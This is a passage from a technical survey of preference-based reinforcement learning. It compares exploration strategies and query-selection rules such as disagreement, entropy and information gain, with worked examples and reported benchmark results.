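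The first term rewards states typical of the current skill, so that different values of $z$ come to produce different behaviour. The second again rewards rare states. On most of the simulated robot tasks, the full method beat PEBBLE when the scripted rater guessed on close pairs. But the method also chooses queries by skill and adds artificial labels, so this result does not isolate the effect of the new pre-exploration.

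### How much pre-exploration helps

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE's two main additions, relabelling and pre-exploration, on Quadruped-walk, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. A scripted rater answered 1,400 queries, and they ran each variant ten times. Relabelling alone improved performance considerably. Adding pre-exploration made learning faster still and raised the final return.

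They attribute the second gain to a better-shaped reward, learned from the rater's answers about more varied clips. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not rule out others, because pre-exploration also changes the experience in the buffer and the policy from which task training starts.

Lee and colleagues also added the same pre-exploration to their on-policy baseline, a version of Christiano and colleagues' method that trains the policy with the PPO algorithm. Performance improved on Quadruped-walk and on Walker, a two-legged robot, but they report no such gain on the third task, Cheetah. PPO cannot reuse old experience to train the policy, so the gains must have come from the clips or the starting policy. Keeping the exploratory clips while resetting the policy would separate the two.

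Later work keeps this phase with few changes. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), for example, uses the same nearest-neighbour reward because nothing else guides the policy until a reward model exists.

### Starting from demonstrations

An expert can also take the agent to states it would not find alone. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tried this on nine games, using three to nine episodes of each recorded by an expert game tester. The policy first learned to imitate these demonstrations, and the first 500 queries compared clips of the imitating policy. In some runs the program also paired each of these clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and automatically labelled the demonstration as better.

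The table compares runs with the full budget of 6,800 labels from a scripted rater, after 50 million steps.

| Game | Expert's average score | Preferences alone | Preferences, demonstrations and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |

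In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are rare, and a player has to do many things correctly to earn any. Most pairs of clips contain no points, so the scripted rater calls them ties. A tie trains the reward model to value both clips equally, which gives the policy no direction. More queries of this kind would not have helped. Human raters did no better at steering the agent. They favoured clips in which it seemed to be exploring, but their preferences trapped it in repetitive behaviour.

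Reaching good states was not always enough. In Private Eye, an agent that started from the demonstrations and then trained on preferences did much worse than one that only imitated them. The automatic labels prevented this. A likely explanation is that without them, the expert's states were in the buffer but appeared in too few comparisons for the reward model to score them highly, so training led the policy away from them.

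Demonstrations are also limited by the expert's skill. In Enduro, a racing game, every trained agent beat the expert, and demonstrations lowered the score. In Breakout, the expert never used the best tactic, digging a tunnel through the wall of bricks and bouncing the ball around behind it. The automatic labels hurt performance there because they marked the expert's weaker play as better.

Lee and colleagues prefer pre-exploration because demonstrations are hard to obtain. When an expert is available, though, the effort is manageable. Ibarz and colleagues found that a fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, brought a significant improvement, and that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance. Of the two approaches, only demonstrations have evidence supporting their use in games like Montezuma's Revenge, since PEBBLE's experiments covered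 simulated robots.

### Exploring while raters answer

PEBBLE's exploration reward stops when the queries begin. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called RUNE that keeps the agent exploring during training and uses the raters' answers to decide where. It keeps PEBBLE's pre-exploration, then trains the policy on

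$$r_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t, a_t) + \beta_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t, a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0 (1-\rho)^t,$$

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over an ensemble of three reward models. Suppose the models assign 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to one step and 0.5 each to another. Both have a mean of 0.5, but the first has a standard deviation of 0.24, so the agent prefers it. The preference is slight. With the starting weight of 0.05 that Liang and colleagues used, the bonus is 0.012, and at a decay rate of $\rho = 0.0001$ the weight halves about every 6,900 steps.

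RUNE's bonus leads the agent to produce more behaviour on which the reward models disagree, while a selection rule based on disagreement can only pick from existing clips. After each refit, relabelling updates the bonus for all stored steps.

Liang and colleagues compared methods with and without RUNE on seven robot-arm tasks, each with two feedback budgets and five runs per setting. RUNE had a higher average success rate in 12 of the 14 comparisons and tied in the other two, where both versions always succeeded. This consistency is stronger evidence than any single result. For instance, on Sweep Into with 10,000 queries, success rose from 0.8 ± 0.4 to 1, but four successful runs and one complete failure would give exactly 0.8 ± 0.4, so the whole gain may come from a single run.

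On the tasks used to compare exploration bonuses, RUNE also learned faster than PEBBLE with a continuing state-entropy bonus computed on the raw state coordinates. PEBBLE with that bonus still did better than PEBBLE without one. Some exploration during labelling therefore seems to help in general, and a bonus tied to the raters' answers seems to help more.

Liang and colleagues also found that RUNE's learned rewards were closer to the true reward by the EPIC distance. They measured this on states from a random policy, which they chose for its wide coverage. But a random policy reaches little of the state space, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate the rewards are in the states that matter for a trained policy.

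*SENIOR* (2025) instead gives the agent an exploration bonus that increases with the ratio of a state's frequency in the behaviour raters preferred to its frequency in the agent's recent experience. This should bring back preferred behaviour that the policy has drifted away from. But the bonus gives the agent little reason to visit states unlike any that raters have approved, because the numerator is close to zero there.

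*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) builds exploration into planning. The agent learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and uses it to simulate possible action sequences. It scores each sequence by its predicted reward and by the uncertainty in its predictions of the reward, the environment's response and the value of the final state. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. This lets the agent head for an uncertain state that it has only predicted, whereas an agent trained on a bonus like RUNE's usually has to come across such a state before the bonus can encourage it to return.

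The planner runs only while queries remain, and then a learned policy takes over. Stopping the planner at that point makes sense as far as reward uncertainty is concerned, because no rater is left to resolve it. Without any pre-collected data, the method succeeded earlier than both PEBBLE-style methods and planners that ignored uncertainty on most robot-arm tasks.

### Several policies instead of one

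A single policy trained on the current reward model tends to produce clips that resemble one another. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB2*, therefore train three policies at once and compare clips across them. One policy, the anchor, maximises only the learned reward. Each of the other two also earns a diversity bonus as long as its return is at least 90 per cent of the anchor's:

$$r_\phi(s,a) + \lambda \log q(i \mid s).$$

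Here $r_\phi$ is the learned reward, and $q(i \mid s)$ is the probability that a separate network, the discriminator, assigns to policy $i$ after seeing state $s$. The logarithm of $q(i \mid s)$ is −1.10 if the discriminator can only guess among the three policies, and −0.11 if it is 90 per cent sure of the right one. A policy therefore earns a larger bonus by visiting states that the others do not. After each feedback session, the program copies the anchor's networks to the other two policies and suspends the bonus for about 5,000 steps, so that all three first adapt to the new reward.

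A maze experiment compared PB2 with the single-agent method from *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which queries only recent behaviour. After the same four answers, both methods learned to favour the upper-left region, which was a dead end. The single agent was still there after 20 answers, but one of PB2's three policies had found a better route by the twelfth. Comparisons between this route and the other policies' behaviour corrected the shared reward model, and the other two policies followed.

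In the maze, PB2 averaged 146 ± 29 over five runs with 20 answers, against 111 ± 14 for the single-agent method and 98 ± 53 for PEBBLE. With eight answers it averaged 19, the lowest of the five methods tested. PB2 probably needs more answers before the variety among its three policies helps.

On simulated walking and running tasks, PB2 and the single-agent method performed about equally when the scripted rater made no errors. PB2 did better when the rater answered at random on pairs whose returns were within 10 per cent of each other. With this rater, PB2 reached a return of about 750 on Walker-walk, compared with about 400 for the single-agent method and 350 for PEBBLE. This suggests that on these tasks the extra policies helped mainly by making clips easier to tell apart, and less by reaching states a single agent would have missed.

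Driss and colleagues also tested three policies without the diversity bonus, each following a different reward model from an ensemble. The models were so similar that the policies did about as well as the single agent on these tasks. This casts some doubt on RUNE, whose bonus depends on disagreement between reward models. If all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way, the bonus is small where a question would be most useful.

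### Collecting every clip before the first question

In theory, an agent could finish exploring before anyone answers a query. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this can work under strong assumptions. Their agent first learns a model of the environment without any reward. For each planned query, it then uses the model to choose two policies whose average features $\phi$ differ in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered:

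$$(\pi^0, \pi^1) = \arg\max_{\pi^0,\pi^1}\; \lVert \phi(\pi^0) - \phi(\pi^1) \rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}}, \qquad \lVert x \rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the sum of the outer products of the feature differences between the pairs already planned, plus a constant $\lambda$ in every direction. In the robot example from the previous section, the features are distance moved and time upside down. If $\lambda = 1$ and 99 planned pairs differ by one unit of distance, a further pair that differs by 3 in distance scores $3/\sqrt{100} = 0.3$. A pair that differs by a single step upside down scores 1, so the agent chooses to turn the robot over. The agent waits until it has run all the chosen policies before sending the clips to raters, then fits the reward and computes the final policy.

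Leaving out some factors, the number of queries needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return grows as $\kappa^2 d^2 / \varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. This number does not depend on how many states the environment has. The result assumes that the true reward is linear in features known in advance, that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the agent can learn an accurate model of the environment.

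The factor $\kappa$ is a serious weakness because it grows exponentially with the largest possible difference in total reward. It is defined as the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of an answer. If the maximum difference is 3, $\kappa$ is about 22, and if it is 10, $\kappa$ is about 22,000. Zhan and colleagues reduce the problem by having raters compare single actions instead of whole trajectories.

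Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, prove a similar result for raters who call single actions good or bad. The number of queries their method needs doesn't depend on the complexity of the environment or the accuracy required of the policy. But they assume that the function describing the rater's answers belongs to a known class, and that for every possible action, the rater's probability of being right exceeds one half by at least a fixed margin.

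Both proposals let raters answer in one batch without waiting for the agent, and the same exploration can serve several tasks. PEBBLE also explores before querying raters, but it has only distances between raw states to guide it. Zhan and colleagues assume a set of features describing behaviour that contains everything the rater cares about, and explore until they have covered it.

### States that exploration leaves out

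Some states are missing from the clips because the explorer's measure of variety gives them little weight. If a robot arm's hand can move half a metre and a drawer slides ten centimetres, a new hand position can count as five times as far away as an open drawer, and it is much easier to reach. The buffer may then fill with arm poses in front of a closed drawer, and comparing those poses does not reveal how much raters value opening it. PB2's discriminator has a similar weakness, since it can distinguish policies by a detail that no rater would notice or care about.

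Other states require skill to reach. A novelty reward gives a robot the same reward for a new way of falling as for its first step, if the two are equally far from the stored states, and falling is easier. Ten episodes also leave little time to learn to walk. Skilled behaviour usually appears only later, when the learned reward guides the policy towards it, and early on that reward is learned from comparisons of unskilled behaviour. Continued exploration makes skilled behaviour more likely to appear but does not guarantee it. In Breakout, Ibarz and colleagues found that scores varied greatly with whether the agent happened to discover the tunnel behind the wall. In runs where the agent did not discover it, raters had no clips of the tunnel to choose.

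## Selecting pairs on which reward models disagree

Exploration produces far more clips than anyone could watch. Ten thousand clips make about 50 million pairs, while a training run usually allows only a few hundred or a few thousand queries. Many selection rules select pairs whose answers the reward model cannot yet predict with confidence. According to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, the most common of these rules measures how much an ensemble of reward models disagrees.

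### How disagreement sampling works

With the three reward models and tenfold candidate pool of Christiano and colleagues, a feedback session that needs 200 answers runs as follows:

1. The program draws 2,000 pairs of segments at random from the agent's behaviour.
2. Each reward model predicts, for every pair, the probability that the rater will prefer the first segment.
3. The program computes the variance of the three probabilities for each pair.
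4. The 200 pairs with the highest variance go to the rater, and all three models train on the answers.

Suppose the models give one pair probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the variance is $(0.4^2 + 0^2 + 0.4^2)/3 = 0.107$. This variance is high, so the rater is likely to see this pair.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measure disagreement by counting the models' votes instead. If a fraction $p$ of the models predicts a preference for the first segment, the variance is $p(1-p)$. This measure is coarse for a small ensemble. Three models score 0 if they agree and 0.22 if they split two to one, so predictions of 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 score the same as predictions of 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01.

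The size of the candidate pool limits how much any such rule can favour rare pairs. If a program keeps one candidate in ten, a given kind of pair can be at most ten times as common among the queries as among the candidates. Suppose one clip in 1,000 shows a robot upside down, so that about one pair in 500 includes such a clip. Out of 700 queries, uniform sampling would include one or two of these pairs, and disagreement sampling could include at most about 14. Nabail and colleagues rank pairs across the whole replay buffer to avoid missing informative ones. Their score also uses the predicted preference, which steers queries towards behaviour that looks valuable.

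### Entropy, information gain and coverage

*Entropy sampling*, which Lee and colleagues introduced in PEBBLE, needs only one model. It picks the pairs for which the predicted probability $p$ has the highest entropy,

$$H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

Entropy is 0.693 nats when both answers are equally likely and falls to zero as one of them becomes certain. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The rule therefore gives priority to pairs with predictions close to 0.5.

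*Information gain* measures how much an answer is expected to reveal about which reward model is right. With $M$ models and a mean prediction of $\bar p$, Shin and colleagues estimate it as

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i).$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which model to trust. Their difference is large when each model is confident but the models disagree.

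The following table compares the measures on three pairs.

| Predictions of the three models | Variance | Entropy of the mean | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.107 | 0.693 | 0.245 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0 | 0.199 | 0 |

Entropy does not distinguish the top two rows, but a rater's answer to the pair in the top row would show which models need correcting. In the middle row, the models all predict that the rater is about equally likely to choose either clip. The two clips might be equally good, in which case neither answer would improve the models much.

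Variance and information gain rank these three pairs alike, but they can rank other pairs differently. When the predictions are close together, information gain is roughly the variance divided by $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$, so the same variance gives a larger information gain when the mean $\bar p$ is near 0 or 1. For example, predictions of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.25 have a variance of 0.013, as do predictions of 0.64, 0.50 and 0.36, but the information gain is 0.078 for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Information gain thus gives more weight to a single model's less certain prediction when the other models' predictions are near 0 or 1.

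*Subspace Inference* describes information gain as the leading rule for choosing pairs when the reward has few parameters. Computing information gain requires a representative sample of the reward functions that fit the answers, which is hard to draw for a large neural network, and three ensemble members are a very small sample.

*Coverage sampling* selects pairs that differ from one another, without using the reward models' predictions. In the version that Lee and colleagues tested in B-Pref, the program joins all the states in both segments of a pair into one vector and measures the straight-line distance between the vectors of different pairs. It then picks pairs one at a time so that every candidate ends up close to a chosen pair.

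Disagreement sampling uses the same models to score every candidate in a session, so twenty near-copies of one comparison receive about the same score and can all be selected together. In the linear model from earlier, suppose the variance of the reward weights along some direction is 1, and each answer adds 0.25 to the information about it. Ten copies of the comparison reduce the variance to 0.29, and ten more reduce it to 0.17. B-Pref therefore also includes hybrid rules, which shortlist uncertain pairs and then choose a varied set from them.

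### Errors that all the models share

The reward models in an ensemble can all agree and still be wrong. For example, the robot described earlier earns its distance minus 2 for every step it spends upside down. In one clip it moves 8 while upright, and in another it moves 11 but spends ten steps upside down. The true rewards are 8 and −9, so the rater would choose the upright clip.

Suppose three linear reward models have learned the correct weight of 1 on distance, but no answer has yet involved a robot upside down. Their weights on time upside down are still their random starting values, say −0.52, −0.30 and −0.08. The models then give the upright clip probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, as in the top row of the table. Disagreement sampling would probably select this pair if it were among the candidates.

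Now suppose that regularisation has pulled all three leftover weights to zero. Every model then assigns the clips values of 8 and 11, which gives a probability of 0.05 that the rater prefers the upright one, as in the bottom row. Selecting pairs by disagreement, entropy or information gain would miss this pair, although the rater's answer would correct a serious mistake. Uniform and coverage sampling could still select it, because they don't depend on the predictions.

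Regularisation is only one source of shared error. The models usually have the same architecture and train on the same answers, so they can all learn the same misleading feature. In the feeding task of Tien and colleagues, a reward that kept rising after the spoon passed the mouth fitted nearly all the labelled data. The models in an ensemble trained on those comparisons might well all assign a high reward to a spoon behind the head. The *PB²* experiments also showed that reward ensembles lose their diversity quickly, which leaves less disagreement to guide later queries.

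*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) tested ensembles on human comparisons of text summaries and found no significant benefit from querying the pairs on which their predictions varied most. On artificial data, where the randomness of the labels was known exactly, the ensemble's uncertainty correlated only weakly with its errors. Larger ensembles improved the correlation, but it remained weak.

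Rescaling the uncertainty estimates does not solve this. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025), which studies how to choose training examples more generally, found that calibrating uncertainty had little effect or made results worse. It warns that on data unlike the training data, the variance of an ensemble may not show what the models have not learned.

### Results with a live agent

Christiano and colleagues tested disagreement sampling by replacing it with uniform sampling while leaving the rest of their system unchanged. A scripted rater answered 700 queries on each robot task and about 5,500 on each Atari game, with five runs per setting for the robot tasks and three for the Atari games. Disagreement sampling made performance worse on some tasks. Christiano and colleagues call the method "a crude approximation" and would ideally have chosen queries by the expected value of the information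 in the answers.

Ibarz and colleagues chose clips at random because they found that, on Atari, selecting them by disagreement did no better than uniform sampling and slowed updates to the reward model. Selecting by disagreement also has a practical drawback, since an ensemble of three requires training three networks.

The results for PEBBLE are more favourable on one task, Quadruped-walk, where both disagreement and entropy sampling beat uniform sampling with ten runs per rule. Lee and colleagues found no such gain on Walker or Cheetah, which they consider simpler. Perhaps almost any set of comparisons is enough to learn the reward on those tasks, or perhaps uncertain pairs often show behaviour the current policy no longer produces.

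B-Pref compared six rules on Quadruped: uniform, disagreement, entropy and coverage sampling, and two hybrids. It ran each rule ten times with 1,000 queries and ten times with 2,000. Disagreement and entropy sampling again did best. The rules that used coverage did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to run. The two sets of experiments support each other, but they used the same task and were run by mostly the same researchers, so they provide little evidence about how often choosing uncertain pairs helps elsewhere.

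Coverage may have performed poorly more because of how B-Pref measured distance than because of the idea itself. Segments on Quadruped last 50 steps, so each pair becomes a sequence of 100 states. Two segments of the same gait can be far apart just because they start at different points in the stride. Swapping the segments in a pair also changes the pair's position, even though the question to the rater is the same. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this second problem but expect it to matter little, because the program is unlikely to draw the same two segments in both orders. A distance based on what raters notice might work better.

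*LEMUR* (2026) also found only a modest gain over uniform sampling when it used entropy sampling from ten times as many candidates, and clip length mattered more than the sampling method.

### Selection from a fixed set of recordings

When the agent keeps acting in the environment during training, the selection rule also affects which clips it later produces. Shin and colleagues avoided this effect by choosing all their queries from existing recordings. After training the reward model on the answers, they used it to assign rewards to the recordings and trained a policy on them without further interaction with the environment.

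They first checked which tasks could measure the quality of a learned reward by replacing every reward in the recordings with zero or a constant. On 12 of 17 datasets, the policies lost little by their measure, so a good score on those datasets is not evidence of a good reward model. For example, a running robot trained on expert recordings scored 468 with the true reward and 511 with a constant one, because the training algorithm largely imitated the expert.

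The table shows scores on the five remaining datasets, each averaged over three runs. A scripted rater answered the queries. A score of 100 matches the performance of a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 matches that of a random policy.

| Task | Uniform | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Half-cheetah, random recordings | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
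| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

Disagreement sampling beat uniform sampling on four of the five tasks. Shin and colleagues write in their discussion that it did so on all five, but their results show that uniform sampling did better on the merging-traffic task.

Three runs are too few to settle the order. Shin and colleagues also calculated interquartile means, which give less weight to extreme runs. By this measure, disagreement's lead over uniform sampling in the medium maze shrinks from 15 points to less than one, so most of that lead seems to come from extreme runs. On the kitchen task, disagreement and information gain change places, with scores of 138.5 and 102.8. Disagreement still beats uniform sampling on all four tasks for which they give this measure.

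The advantage of disagreement sampling also depended on how much feedback came before it. On the half-cheetah, the advantage was largest when disagreement sampling replaced random sampling after 50 queries, and smaller when it did so after 25 or 100. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 answers are too few to train an ensemble whose disagreement is informative, while 100 are enough to learn a good reward without careful selection.

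Another test, on a hopping robot, varied the ensemble size. Disagreement sampling scored 1,025 with three models, 1,116 with seven and 1,100 with fourteen. Information gain varied less, scoring 1,089, 1,092 and 1,129 with the same ensemble sizes. Disagreement sampling may have done worst with three models because three votes measure disagreement only coarsely, but differences of this size could also be noise.

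Shin and colleagues also tried replacing the ensemble with *dropout*, which needs less computation. Dropout switches off random parts of a single network so that repeated predictions differ. Choosing queries by dropout disagreement did worse than uniform sampling on four of the five tasks. With a different algorithm for training the policy, however, dropout did better than ensembles. The best way to select queries may therefore depend on the algorithm that later trains the policy on the reward.

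Shin and colleagues also ran a study with six people. In the medium maze, disagreement sampling again did best, scoring 122.6 compared with 134.6 for the true reward. This is encouraging because people answer less consistently than a scripted rater.

### Uncertain pairs are often close calls

A pair that is hard for the reward models to predict may also be hard for a person to judge. Mu and colleagues show mathematically why disagreement sampling favours such pairs. They assume that each model estimates each segment's return with an independent error of the same typical size. Under this assumption, the variance of the predicted preferences rises as the true returns of the two segments get closer.

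The reason is the shape of the Bradley–Terry formula. A small change in the gap $g$ between the two predicted sums changes the predicted probability by about $p(1-p)$ times as much. The variance of the predictions is therefore roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) \approx [p(1-p)]^2\, \mathrm{Var}(g).$$

The factor in front is 0.0625 for two equally good segments and 0.002, about 30 times smaller, for segments whose returns differ by 3. Information gain is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, without the square, so it falls by a factor of only about 5.5 over the same range. It should therefore favour pairs with similar returns less strongly than disagreement does.

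The assumption of independent errors is doubtful when two clips look almost the same. Each model is then likely to make nearly the same error on both, and these errors cancel in the difference between its two predictions. Disagreement sampling should therefore favour pairs of clips with similar value more than pairs that look similar. A fast crawl and a slow walk may have about the same value but look different. A rater may find them hard to compare, but the answer helps determine how much speed matters relative to posture.

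B-Pref includes a *tie rater*, which calls two segments equal if their true rewards differ by less than a threshold. The threshold is a tenth of what the current policy earns in an average segment. If the policy earns 400 in an episode of 1,000 steps, it earns 20 in an average segment of 50 steps, so the rater declares a tie when two segments differ by less than 2. If the policy earns 900 per episode, the threshold rises to 4.5.

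With 2,000 queries on Quadruped, the tie rater declared more ties under disagreement and entropy sampling than under the other rules, but the agents trained with those two rules still reached higher returns. A tie is still useful when the models disagree. If they predict preference probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a tie moves the outer two predictions towards 0.5. Christiano and colleagues also found ties informative as long as they were not too common.

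On Quadruped, agents even did better with the tie rater than with an error-free rater that always picks a winner. One likely reason is that a forced choice exaggerates tiny differences. If two segments differ in reward by 0.01, the error-free rater still prefers one, and training pushes their learned rewards apart, whereas a tie keeps them close.

These results depend on raters admitting when a pair is too close to call, but people may guess instead. A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry formula picks the worse segment 45 per cent of the time if the true rewards differ by 0.2, but only 5 per cent if they differ by 3. A rule that selects close pairs therefore collects more wrong answers. In B-Pref, agents often performed poorly when raters made mistakes, whether on close pairs or at random.

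### Pairs that raters skip

B-Pref's *skip rater* declines to compare two segments when both earn less than a threshold, which it calculates the same way as the tie rater. This models a person who sees two failures and may not want to call either better.

This leaves poor behaviour largely unlabelled. In the earlier example, one stored segment in ten showed a robot upright, so about 567 of 700 random pairs compared two segments in which it was down. If segments on the ground fall below the threshold, the rater skips all 567. In about 126 of the remaining 133 pairs, the rater prefers an upright robot to a fallen one, and the other seven pairs compare two upright segments. The rater never gives a preference between a robot that lies still and one that is pushing itself up. The reward model has to extrapolate the differences between states on the ground, so it may give a fallen robot little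 help in getting up.

Disagreement sampling can increase this waste. A skipped query adds nothing to the training data, so the models may continue to disagree about similar pairs. The program then selects more of these pairs in the next session, and the rater skips them too. If skipped queries count towards the feedback budget, they could use up a large part of it.

Experiments on skipping have given mixed results. Agents on Quadruped did better with B-Pref's skip rater than with the error-free one, but in Tien and colleagues' experiments, skipping pairs of poor trajectories led to far worse policies. Timing may explain the difference. B-Pref's threshold starts low and rises as the agent improves, so the rater still ranks many failures early in training, when the agent produces little else. Tien and colleagues trained their reward model once, on a fixed set of trajectories, so nobody ranked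 the failures that the rater skipped.

### Selecting pairs that are easy to tell apart

Some methods try to keep the benefit of uncertain pairs while sparing raters the close calls. In S-EPOA, Mu and colleagues train the agent in a set of distinct skills and estimate the return of each. They score a pair of segments from two skills as

$$(1 + D)(1 + V),$$

where $D$ is the difference between the estimated returns of the skills and $V$ is the variance of the predicted preferences, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with the maximum variance but no difference in return scores 2. A pair with $V = 0.6$ and $D = 0.5$ scores 2.4, so the program prefers it.

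The method is limited because it estimates returns from the learned reward. If the reward model wrongly assigns two skills equal returns, the method scores the pair as a close comparison, even if a rater would see at once that one is better.

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses raters' skips to predict which pairs are easy to judge. The method trains a network to place segments close together if raters found them too similar to compare, and far apart if raters had a clear preference. It favours pairs that lie far apart, then chooses among them by how much the reward models disagree. Mu, Hu and colleagues tested it on nine robot tasks, using fixed recordings and a scripted rater that skipped similar pairs. It beat the method of Shin and colleagues on all nine tasks at the lower of two skip rates, and on eight at the higher. At the lower rate, for example, it succeeded in opening a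 drawer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the method of Shin and colleagues. Filtering out close calls before selecting by disagreement therefore seems to help when raters refuse to judge them.

*SENIOR* drops uncertainty from the selection rule altogether. Its starting point is that a clip of a robot arm barely moving can have a very uncertain reward while showing a rater almost nothing about the task. The program selects pairs in three steps:

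1. It draws random pairs of segments from the replay buffer.
2. It keeps the 30 per cent with the most motion. To measure motion, it estimates how densely the positions of the robot's hand cluster within each segment. A hand that stays in one place produces a high density and a low motion score.
3. It finds the main direction of movement in each segment and selects the pairs whose directions differ most.

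The third step may be flawed because the program finds the main direction by principal component analysis, which identifies a line but not which way the hand moved along it. Movements to the left and to the right therefore have the same principal line. Unless the program sets the sign in some other way, it may treat similar movements as opposites, or the reverse.

On six simulated robot-arm tasks with five runs each, adding SENIOR to PEBBLE raised the average success rate from 53 to 86 per cent. Part of this gain came from SENIOR's exploration bonus. A separate test used a different base method, which succeeded 54 per cent of the time without SENIOR. The selection rule and the bonus each improved on that rate when used alone, and the two together did best, at 97 per cent. Selection contributed most to turning a door lock, and exploration to pressing a handle.

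The gains may arise because clips with a lot of motion more often show the arm doing something relevant to the task. They probably do not come from sparing raters difficult judgments, because a scripted rater answered all the queries, and it can compare two nearly identical clips as easily as two very different ones. These experiments did not test whether SENIOR's pairs also lead people to make fewer mistakes.

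SENIOR also tested discarding the rater's answers to low-reward queries. Its selection rule then did worse on both tasks tested, which suggests that its comparisons of poor behaviour were useful. With a rule that queries only recent behaviour, discarding these answers improved results on one of the two tasks.

Some tasks require the arm to hold still at the right moment, for instance to keep a handle pressed down. A program that selects clips with high motion scores will rarely show raters this behavior, so the reward model will mostly extrapolate the reward for holding still from clips in which the arm moves.

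## Selecting pairs that matter to the policy

Asking a rater to compare two clips wastes their time if neither answer would change what the agent does, even when the reward model is uncertain about the pair and the rater can judge it easily. Christiano and colleagues wanted to choose queries by how much the answers would help the agent, but used disagreement as a rough substitute. Later methods come closer to this.

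### The expected value of information

The *expected value of information* of a query is the improvement in the agent's return that an answer would bring, averaged over the answers the rater might give:

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[J(\pi) \mid D, q, y]\Big] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[J(\pi) \mid D].$$

Here $D$ is the set of answers so far, $y$ is the answer to the new query $q$, and $J(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward. The inner expectations average over all rewards that could be the true one, each weighted by its plausibility.

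The robot from the earlier sections can walk 8 units upright, or tumble 11 units and spend ten steps upside down. In this example, the rater is equally likely to deduct 2 for each step upside down or to deduct nothing. Walking is worth 8 in both cases. Tumbling is worth −9 or 11, an average of 1, so with no further answers the agent should walk. If a query revealed which case was true, the agent would get 8 in the first and 11 in the second, an average of 9.5. The query is therefore worth 1.5.

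A second query compares lying still on the back with lying still on the side. The reward models disagree completely about the answer, so disagreement sampling might well select this query first. But neither behaviour can be worth more than 1, so the agent should walk whatever the rater answers, and the query has no value.

Computing this value for real queries is impractical. For every candidate pair and every possible answer, the program would have to refit the reward model, train a policy on it until the policy stopped improving, and evaluate the result. Choosing one query from 2,000 candidates with two possible answers each would take 4,000 complete training runs. Even then, the calculation would not account for how the answer affects the clips available later.

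Simpler versions are hard to compute too. The method of Zhan and colleagues has to find the two policies that differ most in directions where the reward is uncertain. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that this search is computationally intractable even when the environment has a finite number of states and actions. Practical methods therefore use signs that are easier to compute to judge whether an answer will matter. The easiest is whether the agent still behaves as it does in the clip.

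### Query-policy misalignment

An agent's next behaviour depends mostly on the learned reward in and around the states it visits now. A rater's answer about behaviour the agent has abandoned may make the reward model more accurate overall without changing the policy. Hu, Li and colleagues named this problem in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and they use it to explain why elaborate selection rules often barely beat random choice.

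In their first experiment, an agent crosses a plane from (1, 1) to a goal at (10, 10), moving at most one unit along each axis per step. The true reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal. A scripted rater answers eight queries, one per session, about five-step segments. The first query is random in every version. The program then chooses the rest by uniform sampling, disagreement sampling or random choice from the agent's latest behaviour, depending on the version.

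Uniform and disagreement sampling mostly picked segments from states the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned considerably better when queries used its latest behaviour. The resulting reward model differed from the true reward, but it penalised detours more strictly, which suited an agent that had to learn to go straight to the goal.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, *policy-aligned query selection*, needs only a small change to PEBBLE. The program picks pairs at random from the ten most recent trajectories, or from the last 30 or 60 on robot-arm tasks. Because it does not measure disagreement between reward models, it needs only one.

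This rule excludes a lot of behaviour. On Walker-walk, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and there is a feedback session every 20,000 steps, so the ten latest trajectories cover only the second half of the interval between sessions, and raters never see clips from the first half. PEBBLE includes more behaviour, though less than its description suggests, because its query buffer had a size of 100 in these experiments.

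Hu and colleagues made only this change to PEBBLE on Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run, and measured how likely the current policy was to produce the queried segments. Both that likelihood and the return rose substantially. This is their cleanest evidence that the selection rule matters.

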